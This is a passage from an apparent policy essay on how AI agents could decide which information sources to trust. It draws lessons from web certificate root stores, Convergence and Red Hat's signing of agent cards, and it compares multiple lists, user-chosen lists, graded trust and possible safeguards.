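| Any one list | 93.6% / 5.9% | 84% / 4.0% | 60% / 2% |
| Two lists | 64.8% / 0.12% | 60% / 2% | 60% / 2% |
| All three lists | 21.6% / 0.0008% | 36% / 0.04% | 60% / 2% |

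If one of the three lists copies another, requiring two lists has no benefit. The original and its copy always agree, so they decide every case and the third list makes no difference. An agent's developer might still believe that two organisations had checked each source.

Lists can also have the same errors even when none was copied from another. If all three lists admit only registered organisations, none will include the parents who tested the school's water.

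Copying lists of trusted signers is common on the web and has caused security problems. Ma and colleagues found that Linux systems that copied Mozilla's list could only trust a root completely or not at all. Mozilla had restricted Symantec's roots in stages. The copies couldn't include those restrictions, and Debian and Ubuntu ended up trusting some of the roots again. *No Root Store Left Behind* proposes attaching a small program to each root certificate that sets the exact conditions for trusting it, so that copies would include the restrictions. AI developers could have the same problem with Cloudflare's registry format, which makes it easy to copy a list and forget to update it.

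Truly independent lists will disagree. Ma and colleagues found that Microsoft trusted some government-run authorities that Mozilla had rejected. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) traces such differences partly to politics and business, and raises the question of whether they divide the internet into separate trust zones. If an agent accepts any source that appears on at least one list, an attacker needs to fool only the most careless list operator.

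Competing lists also mean more work for the sources. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that commercial products for identifying AI agents use incompatible credentials and rely on different root authorities. If lists of news sources developed the same way, a large broadcaster could apply to all of them, but a two-person newspaper might only manage one.

### Letting users or deployers choose

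In 2011, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence, a Firefox add-on that let users choose whom to trust instead of relying on the browser's list of certificate authorities. The add-on compared the certificate a website sent to the user with the certificates it sent to several servers, called notaries. An attacker who intercepted one person's connection could not normally intercept the connections of notaries elsewhere. Users who lost confidence in a notary could replace it.

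In ImperialViolet's *Why not Convergence?* (2011), an engineer who worked on Chrome explained why the browser would probably not adopt Convergence. The engineer estimated that 99.99% of Chrome's users would never change the default notaries. Google would need those notaries to always work, so it would end up running them. Chrome would then report to Google which sites people visited, and Google would have more control than before. Convergence also had no good way to handle websites on private networks, which outside notaries can't reach, or the login pages of public Wi-Fi.

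Convergence remained an add-on and soon stopped working. F5's *Convergence Replacement Throwdown* quotes Ivan Ristić, whose company Qualys ran four of the notaries. Ristić said the developers lost interest and a change in Firefox broke the add-on for good. An alternative that depends on a few volunteers is a weak check on a large company because it can stop working when they lose interest.

If an AI assistant had a billion users and 99.99% kept its default list of trusted signers, only 100,000 would choose their own. Even if the 99.99% estimate was too high, the default list would still determine what most people could read.

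People who do change their lists can make themselves less safe. In *Rusted Anchors*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined volunteers' computers and found 1.17 million root certificates that were not on the public lists. They identified 5,005 organisations behind these certificates and found serious security flaws in how some of the organisations operated. Some people may have installed such certificates knowingly, but others may have got them from an employer, with a program, or under government pressure, as in Kazakhstan.

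Organisations that deploy AI agents are better placed than individual users to choose which sources to trust. A hospital could have its librarians maintain a list of medical sources and update it every month. Its patients would depend on the librarians' judgement, but a mistake at one hospital wouldn't affect every other hospital's agents. Maloyan and Namiot's action gate also leaves the choice of trusted sources to the agent's owner, and a company with security staff can make that choice more easily than someone at home.

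Most users will keep the default list of trusted signers, so an AI developer that wanted to share control could make the default a combination of several outside lists. But the developer would still pick those lists and could drop one that caused it trouble.

### Giving sources different amounts of trust

An agent could read any source that is on at least one list but take an action, such as cancelling a prescription, only on information from a source that is on at least two. With the three independent lists, it could read 93.6% of the honest small sources, while only 0.12% of the bad ones could prompt an action. It could also show users unlisted pages with a clear label, so that they could still see the remaining 6.4% of honest small sources.

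A bad source can mislead people without prompting any action. Under this rule, 5.9% of bad sources could still feed false answers to the agent, and labels don't reliably stop a model from treating what it reads as true.

Red Hat, a software company, has tried a form of graded treatment with agent cards, the documents in which AI agents describe themselves to each other. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes signing these cards through Sigstore when developers build an agent. Organisations can start in an audit mode, which records failed signatures but blocks nothing. In enforcement mode, the software blocks cards with invalid signatures but still accepts unsigned ones.

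Accepting unsigned cards lets teams start signing at different times without breaking anyone's system. But an attacker who replaces a signed card could leave the signature off, and the card would still pass the signature check. The software could prevent this by keeping a record of which agents had signed before. Red Hat has a separate check on the program that presents the card, and describes the work as still under development.

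### How the designs compare

| Design | Who can join | Who can remove a signer | What one compromised party can forge | Who can see a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the source's own website | Anyone with a web address | The address's registry, or a court | The hosting company can forge that site's signatures; a registry can forge those of every site under it | The source, if it checks |
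| Self-made identifier | Anyone, any number of times | Nobody, though agents can ignore it | Only that identifier's signatures | Nobody decides who joins |
| Sigstore | Anyone with an accepted login | The login provider, or Sigstore by dropping the provider | From one account's signatures to everyone's | Anyone can see false certificates in the log; refused logins don't appear there |
| Several lists, any one enough | Any source that satisfies one operator | Only all the operators that list it, acting together | One operator can admit any number of impostors | Anyone, if the lists are public |
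| List chosen by a user or deployer | Whoever the chooser accepts | The chooser | Impostors can deceive only those who use that list | Often only the chooser |
| Graded trust | Anyone, with little influence at first | Whoever sets the weights | Whoever sets the weights can promote any source | Usually only the developer |

An AI developer could combine several of these methods. For example, a newspaper could publish its own key, the operators of several independent lists could confirm that the key belonged to a real newspaper, and a public log could record every change of key. An attacker who hijacked the newspaper's web address would still need the list operators to confirm a new key, and the newspaper could see the attempt in the log. A fake newspaper could still publish a key, but agents would give it little weight until it appeared on a list.

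### Safeguards that AI lists could borrow from the web

Each operator can make mistakes or act unfairly, however many lists there are. The web has tried several safeguards, but some barely exist even there.

| Safeguard | Record on the web | Use in systems that AI depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Long; Mozilla has had a written policy since 2004 | Cloudflare and C2PA publish theirs |
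| Public record of additions and removals | Good at Mozilla, less complete elsewhere | Untested for lists of sources |
| Public incident reports | Strong | Untested |
| Notice before removal | Usually two months or more, except in emergencies | Untested |
| Appeal to an outside body | Almost none | Untested |
| Separation of issuer from list operator | Partial; Google does both jobs | IPTC separates them, but for only eight publishers |

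Published criteria are the easiest to adopt, but they can still let an operator decide as it likes, as Chrome's do. They are more useful when outsiders can compare them with actual decisions. Ma and colleagues could do this for web trust lists because most operators publish their lists. They collected 619 dated versions of ten lists, with Mozilla's going back to 2000, and saw which operators were slow to remove a bad authority.

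A record of additions and removals doesn't show who applied and failed. Mozilla discusses applications in public, so people can see whom it rejects. Whoever runs an AI list would need to do the same for anyone to notice if, for example, they rejected most applicants from one region.

Public discussion and incident reports often reveal problems that audits miss. Ma and colleagues credit Mozilla with discovering that one certificate authority, WoSign, had secretly bought another, StartCom. But Mozilla's process suits organisations with staff who can answer detailed questions for weeks. A list of news sources would need a simpler process for small publishers, such as a short form and free help from the operator.

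Warning a source before removing it gives it time to correct a mistake or find another list, but the delay is dangerous when an attacker already has the signing key. An operator could instead suspend the key immediately, publish its reasons within a day or two, and restore the source unless a review confirmed the decision within a few weeks. Chrome's quick block on eMudhra's weak keys shows that emergency suspension can work, but the web has little experience with outside review.

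The nearest example is the EU's rule on qualified website certificates (QWACs), which gives national supervisors a say when a browser maker acts against one. The rule is too new to have much of a record, and it involves governments, which have their own reasons to favour or silence particular news sources. A review panel with members from several countries might be safer, but it would have to work quickly. If whoever runs a list removed a local newspaper a week before an election, a successful appeal six months later would be of little use.

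Separating issuers from list operators would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but list operators might then lack the kind of knowledge that helped Google catch Symantec's false certificate. A company could still report what it finds to an independent list operator, which would make the decision.

These safeguards all apply to who is on a list. They don't cover an AI agent that recognises the newspaper's signature but skips its report because the report ranks low. Checking for that would require a record, for each answer, of the pages the agent found but didn't read. Developers could keep such records and show them to the user who asked the question, but publishing them would reveal what people had asked.
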